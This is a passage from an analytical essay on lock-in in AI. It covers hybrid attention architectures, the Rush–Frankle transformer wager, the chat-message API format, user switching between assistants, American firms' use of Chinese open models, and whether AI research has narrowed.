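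Later versions update the table more carefully. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one of them, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each new token, KDA looks up what the table already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference. It also lets each row of the table fade at its own rate, whereas its predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, uses one rate for the whole table.

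State-space models, which came from control theory, also carry a state of fixed size. The best known are S4 and Mamba, and the second version of Mamba is closely related to linear attention. Sparse attention keeps the softmax but compares each token with only some of the others, such as its neighbours or those that a quick search selects.

Hybrid architectures keep full attention in some layers for exact recall and use a mechanism that needs less compute in the rest. Their total compute still grows quadratically with sequence length. If a quarter of the layers keep full attention, the quadratic part is a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer.

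Diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and refine many tokens at once over several passes, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. The network that does the refining is usually a transformer, so a switch to diffusion would not necessarily displace the architecture. When Potts asked Rush whether diffusion would count as a departure, Rush answered that diffusion and transformers are not the same kind of thing.

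### What has changed since October 2025

On 2 October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, which ranks models based on users' comparisons of anonymous answers. None of the top ten models was known to use an alternative or hybrid architecture. The only known example in the top 30 of any Chatbot Arena ranking was MiniMax-Text-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax, on the web development list.

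In published results for models with around 1.5 billion parameters, the recurrent RWKV-7 beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on several tests of common sense but scored 43% to Qwen2.5's 61% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Among larger models, the hybrid Jamba scored far below Qwen2.5 but fairly close to Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. Jamba needed 4 gigabytes of cache for 256,000 tokens, while Mixtral needed 32. The models had different training data, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of architecture alone.

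Just before publication, Fichtl and colleagues added that models combining full attention with a less computationally demanding kind had reached the top five in web development and the top 20 for text by 13 May 2026. Their examples, which include Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4, mix full or compressed attention with sparse attention, which differs less from full attention than linear attention does.

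Linear attention reached large models at about the same time. Qwen's documentation for Qwen3.5 lists 60 layers in 15 identical groups, each with three linear-attention layers (Gated DeltaNet) followed by one full-attention layer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the same three-to-one ratio, with KDA for the linear layers. Moonshot reported in its announcement that K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested. Both were then among the best available.

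| Model | Date | Layers that combine information across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 2025 | Mostly linear, with full attention every eighth layer |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 45 linear, 15 full |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | All full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Three linear to one full |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | September 2026 | 34 of 45 apparently KDA |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | Three linear to one full |

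李 (2026) reported in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* that the configuration file for GLM, a model from Moonshot's competitor Zhipu AI, combines ideas from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

MiniMax was the first to bring a linear hybrid into the rankings, but its later M2.5 uses full attention throughout. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026) attributes this choice to reliability. The article, subtitled "Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore", compares four Chinese models released within three weeks of each other.

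A start-up called Subquadratic has gone furthest in extending the length of text a model accepts. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, reports that its Savant model, released on 2 December, uses sparse attention and accepts 4 million tokens, about four times the limit of the leading models. At that length, full attention in the model of width 8,192 would take 81 times as much computation as everything else. Savant is good evidence that a small company can sell a model without full attention. Its long window doesn't show how well it reasons over that much text, though, and the company's chief executive says that its customers typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when their models accept a million.

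OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the layer designs of their flagship models, so nobody outside the companies knows how far the strongest models have changed. Moonshot, by contrast, lets anyone download its models, most recently Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). OpenAI seems to regard the choice of architecture as an open question. In June 2026 it hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to lead its architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer and part of his start-up's team back to the company.

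### Converting trained transformers

A developer can make a hybrid from a finished transformer instead of training one from scratch. It replaces attention in some layers with linear attention, then trains the model until it recovers most of its ability. In the standard layer described above, attention holds 4d² of the 12d² weights, so converting three-quarters of the layers affects at most a quarter of the model's weights. The feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what the model has learned, can stay unchanged.

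The difficult part is deciding which layers to convert. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that some layers are critical for finding and matching details in a long text, and that a model may get worse if those layers lose full attention. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 53 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60. A follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), defines the goal as finding the set of layers that performs best after the recovery training, because performance right after the swap may be a poor guide.

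Developers can also convert a model partway through training. Zhipu began training GLM-5.1 with full attention, which is well understood, and later switched to sparse attention, which takes less compute to run.

Converting trained transformers to a new architecture is a gateway technology, like the rotary converter. It lets developers reuse their earlier investment, which removes one reason for staying with transformers. But it also gives them a reason to keep training transformers to convert. Conversion works best for designs that closely resemble the original, and an architecture with no counterpart to a transformer's layers would gain little from it.

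### Lock-in or merit

The case for lock-in rests on the feedback described above and on the fact that few people had tested the alternatives at full size before 2025. Fichtl and colleagues themselves say that the maturity of the transformer's infrastructure makes switching costly. A design that looks promising at one billion parameters needs a sponsor before anyone can test it at a hundred billion, and sponsors prefer designs whose results they can predict. Researchers who want others to use their work also have reason to choose the transformer.

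Some evidence suggests that the transformer has stayed dominant on merit. Forms of attention that need less computation existed by 2020, but they would have saved GPT-3 less than 3% of its computation, so the years developers spent ignoring them need not indicate lock-in. Developers adopted hybrids soon after long texts made the savings large. They also kept full attention in some layers, as the proofs about recall would lead one to expect. If habit alone had protected full attention, so many designers would have had less reason to keep it in a quarter of their layers.

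Comparisons with equal computing power would help separate the two explanations. Fichtl and colleagues report two that favour hybrids: MiniMax found that its linear hybrid reached a lower error than full attention on the same computing budget, and Mamba-2's developers found that a mixture of layers could beat either kind alone. But MiniMax later went back to full attention, so a lower training error was evidently not enough to keep its engineers using the hybrid. The tests in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, in which KDA beat Gated DeltaNet by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics, are less relevant because both methods are linear.

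"Equal computing power" can also mean either the same number of operations or the same spending on chip time. Suppose a new design needs 20% fewer operations than a transformer for the same quality, but its kernels reach only 35% of a chip's peak speed while the transformer's reach 70%. Despite needing fewer operations, the new design costs more to run because it takes 0.8 × 70 / 35 = 1.6 times as long. The gap between the two comparisons would measure how much of the transformer's lead comes from the hardware and software around it, but researchers seldom publish both figures.

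Full-scale results are better evidence than small tests, but they have more confounding factors. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.5 scored 63.2 on LongBench v2 and 68.7 on AA-LCR, both of which test reading long documents. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which had no linear layers, scored 61.0 and 70.0 while using nearly twice as many parameters per token. Losing full attention in three-quarters of the layers evidently did not ruin Qwen3.5's ability to read long texts. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this gain comes from several changes to the design, data and training, and nobody has published how much attention alone contributed.

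Hybrids spread too quickly for the transformer's lock-in to have been strong. Alibaba previewed its design in September 2025, and within 14 months at least three other developers had released models with roughly the same mixture. The lock-in was weak partly because a hybrid is a modest change. Modular, which makes software for running models, defines Qwen3.5's configuration as an extension of the one for Llama 3, an ordinary transformer from Meta. AI has also made new kernels easier to write. Kimi says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimisation late in the model's development.

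These reasons for the quick spread do not apply to more radical designs. An architecture without layers, tokens or a separate training phase could not reuse the serving software or the trained weights. Engineers would also have to relearn how the model behaves, which they must partly do even with hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that mixing two kinds of layer may reorganise the model's internal computation. Safety methods developed for transformers would need similar work. There is good evidence that developers can replace parts of the transformer once doing so is worthwhile, but almost none about whether they would replace all of it.

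The hybrids may be developing their own convention. *FG²-GDN* (2026), a study of improved linear attention, used three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer in all its models, following Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear. Keeping the ratio fixed made the comparison between linear methods fair but left the ratio untested. If enough developers copy it to keep their own comparisons fair, it could persist as QWERTY did, although a developer can change the ratio in the next model far more easily than typists could change keyboards.

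### The Rush–Frankle wager

Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, then a computer scientist at Harvard, made a public bet that comes due on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most benchmark tasks in language processing on that date. Rush took the other side because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new, and he had S4 in mind as a candidate. By October 2022, Rush already expected to lose.

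Forecasters on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold have disagreed about the result. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed a 98% chance that transformers would still lead. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which uses the wording of the bet, showed 64%. Some of the difference may reflect the hybrids released between those dates, and Metaculus had only 19 forecasters. But Manifold's traders were also guessing how the two men would define their terms. One trader asked whether hybrids such as Jamba count. Another reported Rush's view that a mixture of experts is still a transformer as long as the experts are transformers.

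Qwen3.5 shows how much depends on the definition:

| What counts as a transformer | Does Qwen3.5 qualify? |
|---|---|
| A model with some full attention | Yes, in 15 of its 60 layers |
| A model that mixes tokens mostly by attention, including linear attention | Yes, in all 60 layers |
| A model that mixes tokens mostly by full attention | No, in only a quarter of its layers |

The second definition comes from another Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* It is so broad that a model with no full attention could qualify. Even the family of models Rush favours might, because Mamba-2 is closely related to linear attention. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is stricter, requiring multi-head self-attention at the core but allowing various modifications. NVIDIA's page for Qwen3.5 simply lists its architecture type as "Transformer".

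Frankle has almost certainly won under either of the first two definitions. Nobody outside the leading companies can say whether he has won under the third, because the strongest models are closed and may have followed Moonshot and Alibaba. Rush told Potts that he would have to talk to Frankle about whether a doubtful case counted.

Whether a model is a transformer or a hybrid makes little practical difference to a business that uses it. Qwen3.5, a hybrid, accepts requests through the interface OpenAI uses for its own models, so a customer can switch to it from a transformer by changing a web address and the model's name.

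## Chat interfaces, message formats and user habits

Customers can swap one model for another through an interface that takes a list of chat messages. It takes this form because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and expected to withdraw soon afterwards. ChatGPT had a text box, a column of alternating questions and answers, and an assistant that replied only when the user wrote something. Most of its competitors still open on much the same screen. The pattern also spread to training data and to the format in which programs send requests to models, neither of which users see.

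### An unplanned standard

Developers in 2022 had other ways to use a language model. They could send the beginning of a text through OpenAI's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and GPT-3 would continue it. To get a summary, a developer might paste in an article and add "In summary:" at the end. GitHub Copilot put a similar model inside a programmer's editor, where it suggested the next lines of code without conversation. OpenAI's research model WebGPT searched the web for answers, and The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that it inspired ChatGPT's interface.

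OpenAI tried narrower products before releasing ChatGPT. In Rachitsky's *Nick Turley*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describes early prototypes, including a coding tool and a bot that joined meetings. Testers kept wanting to use them for other things, so after a few months the team gave up on specialised products and decided to release something open-ended. It released ChatGPT ten days later, planning to collect data over the holidays and then shut it down. Turley calls chat "the simplest way to ship at the time" and is baffled that so many companies copied it.

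In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) makes the choice sound more deliberate. He writes that OpenAI had noticed that developers enjoyed talking to the model on the API's test page, and built a demonstration around that experience. But according to a Forbes account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on specialised products, and returned to it in November after those failed to catch on inside the company. In OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), the research chief Mark Chen recalls that a colleague asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five answers acceptable. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), but a million had signed up within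 five days.

Most of these accounts are recollections by people who had reason to like a story of accidental success. They differ on how much OpenAI believed in chat, but none describes anyone choosing it as a lasting standard. Turley says that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been in the API for at least six months and that anyone could have built something similar.

The launch looks like one of Arthur's small events, though chat would probably have become popular without it. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Meta had put its BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022. Chance had more influence on details such as ChatGPT's subscription price. Turley chose $20 a month using a four-question survey on OpenAI's Discord server, because he had run out of time to follow most of an expert's advice. Many other companies then charged the same.

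### From a screen to a data format

OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model on dialogue. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI converted the training examples for InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed single instructions, into dialogues and mixed them in. Trainers also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained the model further to produce the kind they preferred. After the public release, users' thumbs-up ratings supplied more preference data, which gave chat an advantage over interfaces with fewer users.

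In March 2023 OpenAI offered outside developers the same structure. Its Chat Completions interface accepts a list of messages, each labelled with a role. A hotel company's program might send a list like this:

| Role | Content |
|---|---|
| system | The company's instructions: answer briefly, and only about bookings |
| user | A guest's question about checking in at noon |
| assistant | The model's earlier reply, that check-in starts at 3 pm |
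| user | The guest's request for an early room |

The model's next reply becomes the fifth message. Software joins the messages into one text before the model processes them, with special markers showing where each role's words begin. Developers train each model on a particular set of markers, and it may perform worse with a different set.

The format takes for granted that a company gives instructions in advance, that one user writes at a time, and that the assistant waits for its turn. It has no natural place for a meeting with several speakers, or for a document that a person and a model edit together. It also treats the model as having no memory, so the program must send the whole list again with each request. Suppose a conversation has twenty questions of 200 tokens and twenty answers of 800. The conversation is 20,000 tokens long, but the twenty requests contain 194,000 tokens between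 them. (Providers often charge less for the repeated part.)

Switching providers is easier because the customer's program stores the conversation and resends it with each request, so it can send the next request to a different company. Google and Anthropic both offer versions of OpenAI's format alongside their own, and the serving engine vLLM accepts it too. DeepSeek has copied both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. This compatibility keeps OpenAI's format in use but makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave.

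Any one firm could replace the format with little work, perhaps a few days of programming, and no company's income depends on keeping it. But someone with a better format would have to persuade developers to train models on it and the makers of serving engines to support it before customers had much reason to use it. Most customers have almost no occasion to reconsider the message list.

New abilities therefore tend to be added to the old format. In autumn 2024 OpenAI recommended a separate Realtime API for speech, which keeps a connection open so that a user can interrupt. It also added audio to Chat Completions, which Willison found much easier to write code for. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a successor to Chat Completions, the Responses API, whose lists can include items other than messages, but it promised to keep supporting Chat Completions. With Responses, a developer can also store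 the conversation on OpenAI's servers and send only what is new. This is convenient, but the customer then has less to take to another provider.

Models that accept the same message format can still behave differently. Turley recalls that OpenAI found it hard to experiment in the API's early days because every change to the model broke developers' applications. A firm that moves to another company's model can expect similar trouble, since its engineers have usually adjusted their instructions to the quirks of the old one. They still have to test the program again, even if the shared format means they don't have to rewrite it.

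### What keeps people with one assistant

ChatGPT is still the most popular assistant, but its share is falling. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Monthly counts are easier to inflate because they include people who open an app only once that month. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives comparable market shares for May of 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 76% to 53% in the year to May, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

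Visits to ChatGPT appear to have grown even as its share fell from 76% to 53%. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports that average monthly visits to all such sites rose by 70% over the year. If ChatGPT's share fell over the same period, its own visits rose by about a fifth (1.7 × 53 / 76 = 1.19). Competitors may have gained mostly from new users, and from existing users who added a second assistant, rather than from people leaving ChatGPT.

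Habit probably keeps some people using the same chat assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 users of chat assistants in late 2025. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. The paper attributes this difference to habit and defaults. The evidence is weak because probably few respondents came from a competitor (most switches in the survey were away from ChatGPT), and those who did may have been harder to please.

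Stored memory makes an assistant harder to leave the more someone uses it. In the interview study *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one participant used several models but kept to Gemini for hobbies, because its memory already included the participant's love of birds and teaching another model would take too much effort. A user can ask an assistant to list its stored memories and paste the list into another, but the list won't include everything from years of conversations. The user also has to reconnect accounts such as email and calendars. Google has an advantage here because it already runs many of its users' email and calendars.

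People also get attached to particular models. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users missed the older model that OpenAI quickly brought it back (Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*). Their attachment kept OpenAI from retiring its own product when it wanted to.

Users can abandon these attachments suddenly. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted Anthropic. ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate then tripled from the previous month, and Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and Canada, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. ChatGPT still had 1.1 billion monthly users that May, so the users who left were either a small fraction of the total or soon outnumbered by new ones.

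### Using several models at once

Most AI enthusiasts use more than one assistant. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers, 82% used at least two and 53% at least three. A survey in *LLMartini* (2025), a study of a tool for combining models, found that 93% used two or more. But Awan and colleagues recruited largely through technology forums, and people in general use fewer assistants. Fortune (2026) reports data from the research firm Apptopia showing that only one in five AI users had more than one app. That figure may be slightly low if it misses people who use a second assistant in a browser, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, which may be true of their respondents but does not follow for the four-fifths of app users who have only one app.

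Businesses use several models more often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys of about 100 very large companies in which the share using three or more model families rose from 68% in May 2025 to 81% in January 2026. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally built its product entirely on OpenAI's models. In 2025 it tested other models and found seven, three of them from other laboratories, that beat its original system on legal tasks. Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at analysing a case before trial. Harvey now uses models from three companies and chooses among them according to the task.

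Firms can change models within weeks when their software makes it easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Use of a new model jumped on release and levelled off within a few weeks, and popular applications used several models at once. Yet when Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, it mostly replaced use of the previous version. Even customers who could change provider by editing a line of code often stayed with the one they had. One explanation the study offers is that they may still have considered Claude the best for programming.

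### American firms and Chinese models

The adoption of Chinese open-weight models by American firms is a good test of how easily businesses can switch. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into it. The investigation found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the committees also obtained details from three companies.

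Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which became public only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

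Cost was a large part of the attraction. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that in internal tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 combined with Anthropic's Fable 5 beat two Anthropic models used together and cost less (杨, 2026, *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*). DoorDash uses a router, a program that decides which model gets each task, to send simpler work to Kimi. A start-up called Lindy replaced Anthropic's models entirely with DeepSeek-V4, though 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026) adds that most firms mix models.

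In the foreword to their joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that Chinese models will be much harder to remove than they were to adopt. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises this as a warning that removal would take several years and billions of taxpayers' dollars. But in the foreword those figures refer to the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. For the AI models, the chairmen say only that replacing products built on them "can take months of work". DoorDash similarly told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

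Both claims can be true if one firm can replace a model in months but a whole economy needs years. Suppose a coding model is built on a Chinese model, a software company uses the coding model in a customer-service product, and a bank builds that product into its own systems. If each of the three firms needs six months to make the change and can't begin until its supplier has finished, the bank will be free of the Chinese model after 18 months. That assumes all three know the Chinese model is there. The case of Composer 2 suggests they might not, and finding the models could take longer than replacing them.

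The comparison with Huawei still exaggerates the cost. Mobile operators had to buy new radios and install them on masts, whereas a firm that replaces a model can keep its servers and much of its software. The firm may lose more afterwards, through higher bills or worse results. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. Firms that prefer the Chinese models for their price and quality aren't locked in, and a better American model could win many of them back.

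A Chinese developer also cannot withdraw a model that a firm has already downloaded. It can change the terms for later versions, and according to the House report, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A customer who wanted the most advanced models might then have to switch to another developer, but the existing system would keep working in the meantime.

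These estimates all come from interested parties. DoorDash was answering investigators who disapproved of its choice, so it had a reason to make leaving sound easy. The chairmen had a reason to make it sound hard, because they were arguing for new restrictions and for a national programme to build American open models.

### Agents and shared protocols

An AI agent can work through many steps on its own and still be used through chat. In October 2026, Willison (2026) asked ChatGPT to check a software repository every hour until a new version of Python appeared, then report back. The job began with a typed chat message, ran without further conversation, and ended with a reply.

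Agents also still use the message list. Suppose someone asks an agent to rebook a flight. The program sends the model the list, along with descriptions of the tools it may use. The model replies with a request to search the airline's timetable. The program runs the search, adds the result to the list and calls the model again. It may repeat this a dozen times before the customer sees an answer. OpenAI's format added a separate role for these results, while Anthropic's puts them in a message with the role "user", even though no user wrote them.

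The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to connect to other software. A service such as a calendar runs a small program that lists what the service can do and accepts requests in a fixed form. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services would take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but takes about 110 with MCP, one for each assistant and one for each service. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and Anthropic later transferred it to a foundation it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

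MCP extends the chat format without replacing it. It standardizes how an assistant connects to a calendar or a database, but not how the assistant talks to its user or how a program sends messages to the model. It is a gateway technology, so a firm that has connected its database to one assistant can reuse most of that work with another. A user who switches assistants has to grant permissions again, and MCP does not transfer the old assistant's memories of them.

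Programmers may be moving away from conversation faster than other users. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes engineers writing a detailed specification, which agents use to produce plans, code and tests, correcting their own work in repeated loops. Because the specification is an ordinary document that the firm keeps, it is easier to give to another company's agents than instructions scattered through months of chat.

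OpenAI wants consumers to move beyond chat as well. Turley expects natural language to last but finds turn-by-turn conversation limiting, and compares ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-based system that came before Windows. Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to rebuild ChatGPT as an assistant that acts without being asked. The assistant would need standing access to users' accounts and a long record of their preferences. If the plan succeeds, the chat window may matter less, but users will find it harder to change provider.

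## Organisations, careers and political interests

Hughes thought that a technological system gets most of its mass from the commitment of people and organisations. This commitment tends to build up in stages. Firms organise themselves around a method that works, people train for the jobs this creates, research money follows, and those who have gained then have political interests to defend. American electricity supply took about forty years to go through these stages. AI has taken little more than ten, though the evidence is stronger for some stages than for others.

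### Firms and scale

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that the AI industry would be concentrated even if markets worked well and no company behaved badly. Developers have found that more computing power and data improve a model fairly reliably, so they compete by building larger ones. Training is a fixed cost, while each extra user costs little to serve. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $100 per user with 10 million users, but $10 with 100 million. A company with more users also gets more data for its next model, and one that owns data centres or designs chips can fit them to its models. Moggi expects the concentration to last unless scaling works less well or governments change who can get computing power. Moggi thinks competition will stay active among companies that build applications on other firms' models, which face lower barriers.

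Model development is concentrated in industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them without a university partner, and universities produced one without a company. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, but its judgement is unlikely to explain so wide a gap between companies and universities.

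A weak point in Moggi's explanation is that the scaling laws describe diminishing returns. In their usual form, a model's error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power. If α is 0.05, roughly the value in early studies of language models, ten times as much computing power lowers the error by only 11%. Scaling therefore concentrates the industry only if customers pay much more for the best model than for one slightly behind it, or if the leader has many more customers to share the cost.

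As the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, many more organisations can afford to work just behind the frontier, even if the frontier itself stays as expensive as ever. If that cost fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost the leader $900 million would cost a follower $300 million a year later and $100 million the year after that. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, because its developers selected their training data carefully.

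Open-weight models are a harder test of Moggi's argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models, and companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models without paying the developers. Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, but do less to increase the number of organisations that can train such a model, and a developer can stop releasing its weights at any time. Moggi is probably right that few companies will work at the frontier, but less convincing on how much power this gives them.

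The leading companies in a concentrated industry can also change. Only Microsoft appears in all three of Moggi's lists of the most valuable companies, for 2005, 2015 and 2025. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

### Skills and the "software engineering lottery"

Students have followed the jobs. According to Stanford HAI, 82% more people earned American master's degrees in subjects related to AI software in 2024 than in 2022. Those subjects include computer programming and applied mathematics, so most of what the graduates know would still be useful if transformers fell out of use. Students also leave quickly when prospects worsen. Enrolment in computer science at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025, as AI took over some of the work that junior programmers used to do.

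More new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took academic jobs in 2024 than in 2022, contrary to the common claim that companies are emptying the universities. The number rose from 79 to 145, while the number hired by companies rose only from 280 to 288. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%.

Existing skills also influence what whole countries work on. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and treated two topics as related if the same people tended to write about both. A country was more likely to develop a new speciality if it was already strong in related ones. China, for example, already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s. This looks like path dependence, although related topics may also grow together because the same companies and governments want both.

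Schieferdecker's "software engineering lottery" extends Hooker's hardware lottery to programming. A firm's existing skills, tools and documents help to decide which ways of using AI succeed there, whatever their merits elsewhere. The same coding agent will seem much better at a firm with precise specifications and thousands of automated tests, which it can use to find and correct its own mistakes, than at a firm where only a few senior engineers know the requirements. Its makers will probably design the next version for firms like the first. Over time, firms may also fit their working methods to one company's AI platform, which Schieferdecker calls software production lock-in.

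Two of the experiments Schieferdecker cites as evidence of AI's uneven effects are relevant to the argument, although Schieferdecker does not test it. In field trials with 4,867 developers at companies including Microsoft and Accenture, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, though results varied widely between trials. In another experiment, developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Both used older tools, so they provide little evidence about today's agents. But they suggest that results depend on the setting and that people can misjudge them. If so, a practice could spread without being the best one available.

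### Whether research has narrowed

Companies now have far more money for AI research than universities do. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues. The study found that researchers were increasingly moving from universities to companies, and that they produced less novel and less cited work the longer they stayed in industry. Secrecy may explain part of this decline, since companies have good reason not to publish their best results.

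The best-known attempt to measure whether the whole field had narrowed came from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?* They took 1.84 million papers posted on a preprint archive up to August 2020, picked out those on AI by their subject labels and vocabulary, and used a statistical model to sort the text into several hundred topics. They then calculated diversity in three ways. One looked at how evenly papers were spread over topics, and another at how different the topics were from each other. The third, the Rao-Stirling index, combines the two:

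D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two different topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every ordered pair. Two completely unrelated topics that each have half the papers give D = 0.5. If one grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off in about 2017, although some checks with other methods showed a decline. When they compared random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was narrower than the rest on every measure. It concentrated on deep learning, advertising and recommendation systems, with less work on health and ethics.

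The difference was less clear across 188 individual organisations, after adjusting for how much each published. Companies' research was significantly narrower in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research, as did Google and Microsoft. Working at the forefront of a fashionable method may therefore narrow research as much as working for a company does.

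Later measurements differ on the timing. Zhou and colleagues found that papers became more evenly spread over topics until about 2012 and less evenly afterwards, when Klinger and colleagues found diversity rising. The two studies used different sets of papers, and the preprint archive was attracting researchers from new parts of AI at the time, which could have made the research there look more diverse.

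*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Growth in AI's share of the field could make the average pair more alike even if AI research stayed as varied as before. AI made up 41% of computer science publications in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. If that share had doubled from about 20%, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would have risen from 4% to 17%.

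A field that concentrates on one topic can also change quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 a year concerned language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers. A field that can move this fast towards language models could presumably move away from them, provided the new subject needs similar skills and equipment.

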